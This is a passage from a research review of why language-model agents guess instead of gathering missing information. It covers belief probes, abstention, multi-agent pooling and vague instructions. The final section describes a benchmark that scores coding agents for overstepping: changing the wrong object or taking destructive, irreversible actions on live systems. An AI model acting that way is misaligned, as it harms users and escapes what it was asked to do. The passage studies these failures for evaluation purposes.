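Another approach is to correct a model's judgment from outside. *SeekerGym* (2026) uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research to test how much of the relevant information an agent finds and how well it can estimate what it has missed. The agents' estimates were imperfect, but conformal calibration could turn them into ranges with a statistical guarantee. This method measures how far off earlier estimates were and widens new ones to match. An agent could then keep searching until even the lowest estimate of how much it had found was enough for the task. The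 guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the ones used for calibration.

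## Failing to notice a gap, and failing to act on it

An agent that guesses may have gone wrong at any of three steps. It has to represent what it has observed, recognize that this is not enough to choose an action, and act on that recognition. Suppose Agent 2 in the Michigan game has received no message and is about to place the cup. It may have lost track of its two clues. It may have the clues right but not notice that neither ties an object to a corner. Or it may notice this and put the cup in the top left bin anyway. The log shows a wrong random guess in all three cases. To find out which step failed, researchers have to read the model's internal state or question the model separately from the game.

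### Representing what the agent has seen

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies both failures in three open models playing games that involve hidden facts. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each pick A or B every round. The model is given the payoffs and every past move, but has to infer how often the opponent picks each letter. The other games are a version of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player does not know the secret word and tries to hide that.

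As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each piece of text. This list is the layer's hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues recorded a hidden state from the middle layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the hidden fact from those numbers. For a fact with two possible values, a linear probe computes the probability

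*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *h* is the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* fits the known answers. The language model itself stays the same. The researchers tested each probe on games it had not seen, and also asked the models about the same facts in words.

The probes were more accurate than the models' verbal reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe. They use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between the true hidden fact and the belief they could recover.

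The models' internal beliefs had weaknesses too. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they picked each letter, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different habits in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65% (chance is 50%). Moves from the middle of a game were harder to recover than the first and last ones, and in long games the beliefs changed too little in response to new evidence. An agent can therefore act as if it lacks a fact it has already seen. Under the Michigan definitions, this is a reasoning error because the fact was available.

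A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. It does not show that the model uses the information, or even that the model computed it, since the probe may have done so itself. If the hidden state contains a record of past moves, a probe could learn to count them. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of probe directly on the game information in the prompt. This probe did nearly as well as the original at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It was near chance at predicting the opponent's type, so the model had done some of that inference. A failed probe proves less, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

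### Recognizing that something is missing

*AgentAbstain*, a benchmark from July 2026, pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with variants in which it should hold back. It reports that the median agent failed to hold back on 41% of the variants of tasks it could do. Some agents may have noticed the reason to hold back and gone ahead anyway, so they failed to notice it in at most 41% of these variants. Missing information was about 1.5 times as hard to detect as a limit on what the agent's tools could do.

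The newest models have this trouble too. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests models as long-term personal assistants, the most common problem was the agent not obtaining or combining information in time. This accounted for 30.2% of the classified problems overall and 46.3% of those for Anthropic's Fable. An agent can also recognize that something is missing but be wrong about what it is. Qwen assumed another record was coming and saved a note to retry when it arrived. On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because no such record had come. Grok instead reread a licensing record, supplied the missing case reference and got the matter resolved.

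*Knowing What's Missing* describes a method that makes the model identify what is missing before it judges whether it has enough information to answer. The model proposes several possible gaps, and the method combines them into one claim and checks it against the text.

An agent may also stop looking for gaps because it has settled on an interpretation. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, measured settling by running the same agent ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to research with a search tool. They took the hidden state at the end of the fourth step of each run and calculated how similar the runs were, using the average over all pairs of

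cos(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*) = *hᵢ*·*hⱼ* / (|*hᵢ*| |*hⱼ*|)

which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. They compared this with how much the number of steps varied between runs. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35.

Mehta and Datta describe this as "settling, not failure". Similarity averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that settles early on the right interpretation saves time. Commitment is premature only if the agent settles before it has gathered or used evidence that would change its course. The experiments did not show an agent rejecting such evidence.

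Similar search results explain much of the correlation, because they led to both similar hidden states and similar behavior. The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for overlap in the retrieved text, and it was also absent on the harder half of the questions. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than adding neutral text of the same length did, but no more accurate.

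Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested whether an agent settles on a move before it finishes reasoning about it. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The later reasoning may therefore do little to change the choice, even if the agent mentions a gap in its information.

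### Letting beliefs decide the action

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether models acted on the beliefs the probes had found. Suppose playing A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 3 and 5 points respectively. A model that thinks the opponent has an 80% chance of playing A should play A, which earns 5.2 points on average, compared with 3.4 for B.

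In about 95% of the A-or-B games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama scored 34, while the best reply to its decoded belief would have scored about 97. Sobotka and colleagues call this failure to turn beliefs into good actions the belief-action gap.

The payoff comparison relies on the opponent's strategy, the one fact that a probe could recover almost as well from the prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the model had the information it needed, but not that it had worked out what the information meant. The models' verbal reports are better evidence of whether they had worked this out. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates.

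The researchers then changed the beliefs by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state. In around 70% of trials of the A-or-B games, this moved the model's choices toward those it made when the new belief was true, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about 50%. Either the models make little use of these beliefs, or the probe had found only part of what they use.

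One obstacle was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The prompt for these games required a single-letter reply, which left no room for written reasoning. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

Reasoning seems to strengthen the link between belief and action. Okcu and colleagues divide the value an agent loses by its choice into two parts:

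Δ = *R* + *I*

*R* is the loss from not taking the best action given the agent's own belief, and *I* is the value of information about the true state. After gpt-oss-20b reasoned, *R* fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while *I* rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Its actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less certain. The figures before reasoning are shaky because the researchers inferred what the model valued from its choices, and the result predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 25% by chance among four possible moves.

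*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) provides similar evidence from tasks that all required an external tool. One large Qwen3 model often judged correctly that it needed the tool but did not call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the version of the model that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points.

### Actions that contradict stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) use a similar term, "action-belief gap", for cases where a model's actions contradict the confidence it has separately stated or revealed. They tested seven models in three settings.

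In the first, the models gave their confidence that a future event would happen, then saw the odds on a prediction market and placed a bet. A model that puts the chance at 70% when the market puts it at 25% should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favored in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. They could handle the arithmetic, since GPT-4o placed perfect bets on a coin toss. The models may have revised their confidence after seeing the market odds, but a model that moves part of the way from 70% toward 25% should still bet on the same side.

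The search experiment is closest to guessing. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told them to use it only if they were unsure. They generally searched more when less confident, but the relationship was loose, and they often answered without searching even when their confidence was close to zero. In the third setting, where a user told the model that its answer was wrong, models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

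Calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behavior, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. Joshi explains that either can occur without the other because calibration compares confidence with the truth, while consistency compares actions with confidence. In the hidden-royal chess games, the stated beliefs were badly wrong, so acting on them would not have helped.

Other experiments show that confidence affects what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on questions they had been less confident about the first time. The researchers also altered the hidden state of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they boosted its confidence and more when they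 suppressed it. However, they had derived the alteration partly from the model's confidence in the abstain option, so the alteration may have acted on that option directly.

Models may therefore use their confidence but apply the wrong threshold for acting. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared decisions that had identical payoffs but were described differently in the prompts. The models' actions varied systematically with an underlying degree of belief, but they did not simply apply the stated rule to their stated probability. An agent that acts whenever it is more than 50% confident will do well on some tasks, but it will guess far too often in the earlier example of the database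 without a backup, where the threshold should be 99.8%.

### Searching on after the source has failed

An agent that ignores its own judgment can also search too much. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions to research with a search tool that sometimes failed without warning, returning paragraphs about something else. At each step, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful, so that the question could not influence the agent. The models they checked judged a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time.

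Most of the agents kept searching even after five results in a row that they judged useless. At that point, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

A long run of useless results takes many steps, so an agent that answers after one may be responding only to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. They took the probability that an agent answers when it has judged every result useless, and subtracted the probability that it answers when it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The difference is positive if useless results make the agent answer, and zero if only the number of steps does.

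| Model | Unaided | Told the step limit | Told to stop after five useless results | Forced to stop after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously a mistake. But when the prompt stated both, the three smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models waited until the new last action and did no better. Showing them a running count of their own useless judgments did not prompt them to stop either.

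In the last column, the software left the agent no option but to answer once it had judged five results in a row useless, so the positive numbers there follow from the rule itself. The rise in success is more informative. It was 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over sources that worked, failed or recovered. Some of that gain came just from making the agents answer, since a rule triggered by random signals did only 1.1 to 2.9 points worse. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without the rule, but its improvement under the rule was small enough that it could be due to chance.

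The enforced rule makes agents guess sooner. When a source has failed, the agent has to answer from memory, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 60% of its forced answers. The rule still helped because a wrong answer scored no worse than no answer. If mistakes did harm, the software should let the agent stop without answering. The limit of five also suited these tests, because every source that recovered did so after at most three failures. If sources recovered more slowly, the rule could make the agent give up just before the source started working again.

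### Missing or unused self-knowledge

These results support two rival explanations of why agents guess. Agents may be unable to tell that they lack a fact, or they may be able to tell but not use that knowledge. The chess results fit the first. Besides the search experiments, the clearest evidence for the second comes from *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026). Aggarwal asked 12 models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search the web, or decline.

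When they saw only the question, the models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time. When they also saw a panel of market indicators, this rose to 54.0%, although the probabilities they stated moved only about three points further from 50%. In a related test, invented indicators had about the same effect as real ones. When the prompt told the models to decide first whether the answer was knowable, they gave forecasts in only 10.2% of cases. An equally long instruction to be thorough left the rate at 47.6%. The models could evidently judge whether an answer was knowable, but they usually did not make that judgment, or did not use it, unless the prompt told them to.

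Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment, even one of 50%. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the 54.0% figure falls to 7.5%, so most of the models were hedging rather than guessing boldly. The effect also varied greatly between models, and some never gave a forecast in the tests with invented data.

Asking a model whether it knows enough may create a judgment it would not otherwise make. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) suggests that a prompt about a model's limits makes it assess itself, while a prompt about a task leaves that assessment implicit. The second explanation therefore covers two failures. An agent may not check whether it knows enough, even though it could tell, or it may make that judgment and not act on it.

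An experiment in the Michigan game could separate all of these. The researchers would stop games at points where an object's place is not deducible and the agent is able to ask its partner. They would then continue each game from the same point under several conditions, for which the explanations predict different results:

| Condition | Agent cannot tell | Agent can tell but does not check | Agent has judged but does not act on it |
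|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent says whether the place is deducible | often wrong | right | right |
| The agent must make that judgment before it moves | guesses | asks | guesses |
| A program gives the agent the correct judgment | asks | asks | guesses |
| The software blocks the placement | asks | asks | asks |

A refusal would have to use up several steps, so that guessing is worse than asking. The test would also need to include games stopped at points where the agent can deduce the place, so that an agent that always says it cannot tell gets no credit. Another condition should add neutral text of the same length, as Aggarwal's did, in case any extra instruction makes the agent more careful.

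In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu and colleagues propose a simpler comparison. One version of a task gives the agent the information-gathering action it needs, and the other makes the same action available without telling the agent when to use it. If the agent does well only in the first version, it can use the information but does not identify the need for it. That result would not show whether the agent failed to notice the gap or noticed it but did not act on it.

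Outside puzzles, agents often have only partial evidence, so their scores need a fair point of comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses a reference player that sees only what the agent sees and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Comparing the agent with a player that knew the hidden facts would penalize it for not knowing things it had no way to find out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds a check on whether the agent's stated belief is complete. If an agent states the same probability that a fact is true across several cases, but its actions differ according to whether the fact is true, it has information that its stated belief leaves out.

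## Agents that must pool what they know

An agent that lacks a fact may be able to get it from a partner in a single message, an option it doesn't have when working alone. But the agent must ask for the fact, or the partner must offer it. Both are difficult because the agent does not know whether its partner has the fact, and the partner does not know that the agent needs it.

In the game with the bear, the cup and the key, Agent 1's clue that the bear goes top left is enough for Agent 2 to solve the whole puzzle. But Agent 1 can't see Agent 2's clues, so it can't tell how useful its own clue is. Agent 2 can also ask the wrong question. If it wants to place the cup and asks about the cup, Agent 1 can't help, since its only clue is about the bear. Agent 2 has to realize that it could work out the cup's position from the bear's, and ask about the bear.

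### Asking and telling in the Michigan game

These results are for Llama 3.1 with written reasoning and no verifier. The per-game figures are approximate and are calculated from the percentages that Peng and colleagues published.

| | Provide and seek | Provide only | Seek only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved | 58.67% | 37.00% | 56.67% |
| Questions per game | 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Clues sent per game | 5.2 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
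| Share of those already sent before | 59.86% | 79.35% | 0.89% |
| New clues sent per game | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The two-point difference between "provide and seek" and "seek only" could easily be chance, but the 20-point difference between "seek only" and "provide only" could not. "Seek only" also beat "provide only" for all three small models, with and without written reasoning. Letting agents volunteer clues as well as ask for them did not always help. Llama 3 with written reasoning solved 52.33% of games when it could only ask for clues and 29.67% when it could also volunteer them.

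The models were bad at choosing what to tell, although telling should in principle work better than asking because it takes fewer steps. Peng and colleagues suggest that useful telling is harder to learn than useful asking. An agent that asks only has to know what it is missing, but one that volunteers a clue has to infer what its partner already knows, what would still help and when to speak.

The last row of the table suggests that agents in all three settings passed on about two new clues per game. The provide-only agents sent ten messages to do it, and every repeat used up one of their 30 steps. Their new clues may also have been less relevant, since nobody had asked for them. Peng and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

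Agents that could both send clues and ask questions rarely asked, sending about ten clues for every question. Of the questions they did ask, 15% concerned an object whose location the agent already knew, and partners failed to answer 13%.

### Partners with different rules

Peng and colleagues also paired agents that had learned to play under different rules. All of these agents had the verifier, which raises success rates, so the right comparison is with matched pairs that also had it.

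| Pair | Games solved | Matched pairs of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek with seek only | 78.67% | 89.33% and 82.67% |
| Provide and seek with none | 78.67% | 89.33% and 94.33% |
| Provide and seek with provide only | 67.33% | 89.33% and 65.33% |
| Provide only with seek only | 41.00% | 65.33% and 82.67% |

The last pair did far worse than either type did when paired with its own type. The seek-only agent shares its clues only when asked, and its partner can't ask, so the partner never gets those clues and sometimes has to guess.

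One-way communication can't be the whole explanation, because clues also flow only one way when an agent that can provide and seek plays with a silent one, and that pair solved nearly twice as many games. The sample thoughts in the prompts suggest another cause. In one, a provide-only agent that doesn't know where a block goes waits for its partner to tell it, and in another, a seek-only agent with a useful clue waits for its partner to ask. Two agents that follow these examples will wait for each other. The silent agent had learned to try one bin after another, so it had less reason to wait. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

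### Playing with people

In addition to the study with 12 students, the researchers ran a larger one with 32 people recruited online, and kept the 30 who met a performance threshold. Each of the 30 played 12 games, three with each type of agent, for a total of 360 games. The games had four, six or eight objects. All the agents had the verifier, and the participants did not know that the agents differed.

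| Agent | Games solved | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 92.2% | 18.99 |
| None | 91.1% | 18.76 |
| Seek only | 87.8% | 19.10 |
| Provide only | 77.8% | 22.07 |

The top two rows differ by one game in 90. But the silent agents relied on trial and error. The environment rejected 3.64 of their placements per game, compared with 1.92 for the agents that could provide and seek. The agents that could provide and seek sent 1.9 messages per game, so each message replaced roughly one failed placement.

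The two types of agent performed about equally well only because a rejected placement counts the same as any other step. If each rejection also did harm equivalent to more than about 0.13 of a step, the agents that talked would have done better overall.

Participants found the silent agents the most confusing and the provide-and-seek agents the least. This is weak evidence, because the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = .045) and the researchers compared several ratings. It is more telling that participants tried to communicate with the silent agents about three times per game, as often as with the provide-and-seek agents, although the silent agents never answered.

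### Hidden profiles

The Michigan agents know from their prompts that their partner has clues too, but members of a group may not realise that anyone knows something they don't. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group must choose among several options. All members receive the same set of facts, which favour a wrong option, and each also receives facts that the others lack. The right option becomes clear only when members combine their private facts.

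People are bad at pooling what they know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts they had in common than on facts only one member knew. It also found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies beyond a bridge, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

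- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No private fact rules out a destination by itself, so an agent could easily treat its own fact as too minor to mention.

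Across 15 models, groups with information split among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. A model's score alone poorly predicted its score in a group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than alone.

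Li, Naito and Shirado tried several remedies with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks.

| Condition | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 23.3% |
| Another agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Prompt mentions that members hold different facts | 36.7% |
| Prompt says to share all information | 46.7% |
| One member has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every member discloses all its facts at the start | 96.7% |

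The last row shows that GPT-4.1 could combine the facts once it had them. It did better than single agents with all the facts, which scored 73.3% on these tasks. The problem was that agents did not reliably share their facts, even when told to share everything. Human groups on the same three tasks scored 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

The differences between the middle rows are uncertain because there were only three tasks. Accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3% after 20. Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups were given a different set of only five tasks.

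The ICML version of the paper adds a remedy that requires each agent to bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading choice. This worked across model families and closed much of the gap.

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups of four agents running a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 95.9% on HiddenBench when the rules made them forward their facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget scored lower. Groups that debated also did less well, because their messages contained conclusions drawn from partial facts, which other agents then adopted. The weakness therefore comes partly from how agents communicate by default, and a rule about what to send can largely remove it.

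### Whether settling on shared evidence is guessing

If all four agents choose East Town, each choice is a wrong random guess under a literal reading of the definition, because none of them knew anything that ruled it out. But the choices weren't arbitrary, because the shared facts favoured East Town without being conclusive, like the evidence in the earlier case of the database with "old" in its name.

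How close a wrong choice is to guessing depends largely on whether the agent had reason to think that something was missing. The HiddenBench agents did not know that their information differed, so choosing East Town before anyone speaks is a reasonable mistake. Once a partner mentions an unfamiliar fact, an agent has evidence that the others know things it doesn't, and it can ask what else they know. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed this in one discussion and said, "Your point about the dam is new to me". An agent that hears about the dam and still agrees on East Town without asking anything is much closer to guessing.

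Whether a wrong choice counts as a guess also depends on whose facts are considered. No single member could deduce that North Hill was right, but the group could have done so by pooling its facts. Choosing East Town can therefore be a guess by each member and a failure by the group to use what it knew. If the agents had shared everything and still chosen East Town, the choice would be a reasoning error for both the members and the group.

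Agreement can make such a choice look better supported than it is. Four agents that favour East Town because of the same shared facts provide no more evidence than one. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that agents who discussed forecasts with identical evidence tended to follow one another and did little better than a single agent. Most of the benefit of discussion came from giving each agent some private evidence.

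### Exchanging evidence, probabilities or decisions

Agents could try to avoid long discussions by telling each other only how confident they are. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example where this conveys nothing. Two agents want to know whether a delivery matches a customer's order. One knows which of two types of connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely to have been ordered, and equally likely to have arrived whichever type was ordered.

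An agent that knows the customer ordered type A puts the chance of a match at 50%, and it would do the same if the order were for type B. The other agent is in the same position, so both report 50% whatever they have seen. Their probabilities are perfectly calibrated but carry no information. If they exchange the connector types instead, they know whether the types match.

Chu and Shen measure what is lost by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after exchanging all the evidence from the uncertainty that remains after exchanging probabilities:

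loss = H(*Y* | probabilities) − H(*Y* | evidence)

where *Y* is whether the connectors match and H is the measure of uncertainty used for Battleship. Here the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all there was to learn.

The same thing happens with the cup in the Michigan game. Before the agents talk, each gives the cup a 25% chance of being in each corner. Exchanging those numbers would not change either agent's estimate, but if Agent 1 shares its clue about the bear, Agent 2 can work out exactly where the cup goes.

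Agents can pool what they know by sharing only probabilities when each agent's evidence bears on the answer separately. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time. An agent whose sensor indicates a fault gives odds of 7 to 3. If all three report those odds, multiplying them gives 343 to 27, or a 93% chance of a fault. Sharing probabilities isn't enough in the connector example, because neither piece of evidence means anything without the other.

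In a fuller test, a product also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Answering "incompatible" every time would be right about as often as combining probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the test's rules.

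Announcing only a preferred action conveys even less than announcing a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which evidence arrives in a chain. Suppose Alice's first piece of evidence makes "yes" 70% likely. Bob's evidence moves that to either 85% or 55%, and Alice's second piece then moves it up or down by 10 points. If Bob reports 55%, Alice may end up at 45% and switch to "no". If he reports only his preferred action, he says "yes" in both cases, so Alice can't tell them apart and sticks with "yes". With these numbers, the agents choose the worse action a quarter of the time.

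### When there is room to tell everything

The Michigan results favor asking, but the advantage of asking depends on how much fits in a message. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that had an error code and another that had a manual listing whether each code required a repair. In theory, if the manual has 64 entries, the first agent needs 6 bits to ask about its code and the second needs 1 bit to answer, while sending the whole manual takes about 64 bits.

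With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code asked first, and 74 when the agent with the manual had to send what it could without knowing the code. A more compact way of writing the manual made everything fit, and sending it unasked then worked as well as asking first on manuals of up to 64 entries. The complete table for a 1,024-entry manual fit into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model misread it in 3 of 25 cases until the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

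This helps explain why asking worked better in the Michigan game and telling worked better in AsymPuzl, where one message can hold everything an agent knows. Cadet and colleagues saw GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 share all their information, which worked every time, even with 20 pieces. GPT-4o tended to send one fact at a time. In runs where both agents could see whether each had finished, its success rate fell from 80% with five pieces to 16.7% with 20.

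The weakest models solved no AsymPuzl puzzles when working together, although GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2 had solved nearly all of them alone with full information. They tended to ignore each other's messages. Llama 3.2 changed each position more than four times on average, which Cadet and colleagues treat as a possible sign of random guessing. Trial and error is unlikely to work, because five colours can be arranged in five positions in 120 ways. GPT-3.5-turbo made few changes while the puzzle was still unsolved, so it failed without much guessing.

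Telling a partner everything also requires knowing what the partner can see. In one failed game, GPT-4o, playing Alice, assumed that Bob could see her view and asked him to confirm it. Bob then gave her an order of shapes that he could not have known.

### The collaboration gap in newer models

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents got a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent solved the same mazes with either the full map or both partial copies.

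The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the agents completed. If a route takes eight steps and the agents end up two steps short, they score 0.75. Nearly all the models scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than alone, and small models distilled from larger ones did especially badly. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with a copy of itself, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

Their opening messages differed in a way that matters for guessing. In one game, o3 gave the row and column of every cell and asked its partner what was in the cells o3 couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini described only the cells next to the start. In another game, GPT-4.1-mini proposed moving right "to reveal more of the maze", although its partner might already have been able to see the next cell.

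Some failures had causes other than guessing. When two Grok-3 agents exchanged the contents of their maps, the first wrongly reported a hidden cell as clear. They also misunderstood each other because one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Agents therefore need a shared way of describing the maze as much as they need to be willing to ask.

The agent that spoke first strongly influenced how well the pair did. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also considerably improved the play of two weaker agents, although o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

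Shi and colleagues used the same kind of maze with newer models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Their agents exchanged either a proposed move or a probability for each possible move. Exchanging probabilities usually worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. But when a small program corrected the probabilities using earlier games, the success rate after four rounds was at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities. For GPT-5.4-nano, most of that gain came from learning that the correct move is almost always down or right. GPT-5 gained slightly more than this rule could explain.

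In that study, passing on full responses instead did not ensure that the next agent could use the information in them. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes this way, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 180 planning tasks. In the simplest type, two agents plan a menu, and each has only part of the numerical data on ingredients and guests' preferences. A harder version describes the preferences in words, and in a third type, three agents divide up work. The scores below are from agents without mathematical tools. They are percentages of the best possible result, and an unworkable plan scores zero.

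| Model | Simple menu, one agent | Simple menu, split | Menu in words, one agent | Menu in words, split | Dividing work, one agent | Dividing work, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 90.7 | 56.0 | 91.7 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 75.6 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.6 | 12.1 | 84.6 | 28.2 | 40.5 | 49.7 |

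Splitting the information barely lowered stronger models' scores on the simple menu, but GPT-4.1-mini's score still fell sharply. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 35 points when the information was split. The researchers had turned off the models' internal reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better at dividing work when they had to talk. Wang and colleagues found in individual cases that discussion sometimes let agents notice and correct mistakes. To check this, they gave every agent the full information and still let the agents discuss it. GLM-4.7 then scored 79.5, about 20 points higher than it did as a single agent or with split information. A partner can therefore help with reasoning errors as well as missing facts, and a group's score combines both effects.

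## Instructions that leave out what the agent needs

When an agent works for a person, the missing fact is often something the person didn't mention. Users leave out details they think are obvious, haven't decided, or don't know themselves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. By studying the project, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. For the rest, it would have had to ask or guess.

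### Vague instructions for routine jobs

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, which tests what coding agents do with vague instructions. It has 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool.

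They varied three things about each instruction:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague aim with hints that the system is live.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Possible damage** has two levels. The job is either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake spreads and can't be undone.

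This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across versions, so any change in an agent's behavior came from the wording.

The agents worked in sealed containers, and nobody had to approve their commands. After each run, a script compared the system with its earlier state. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

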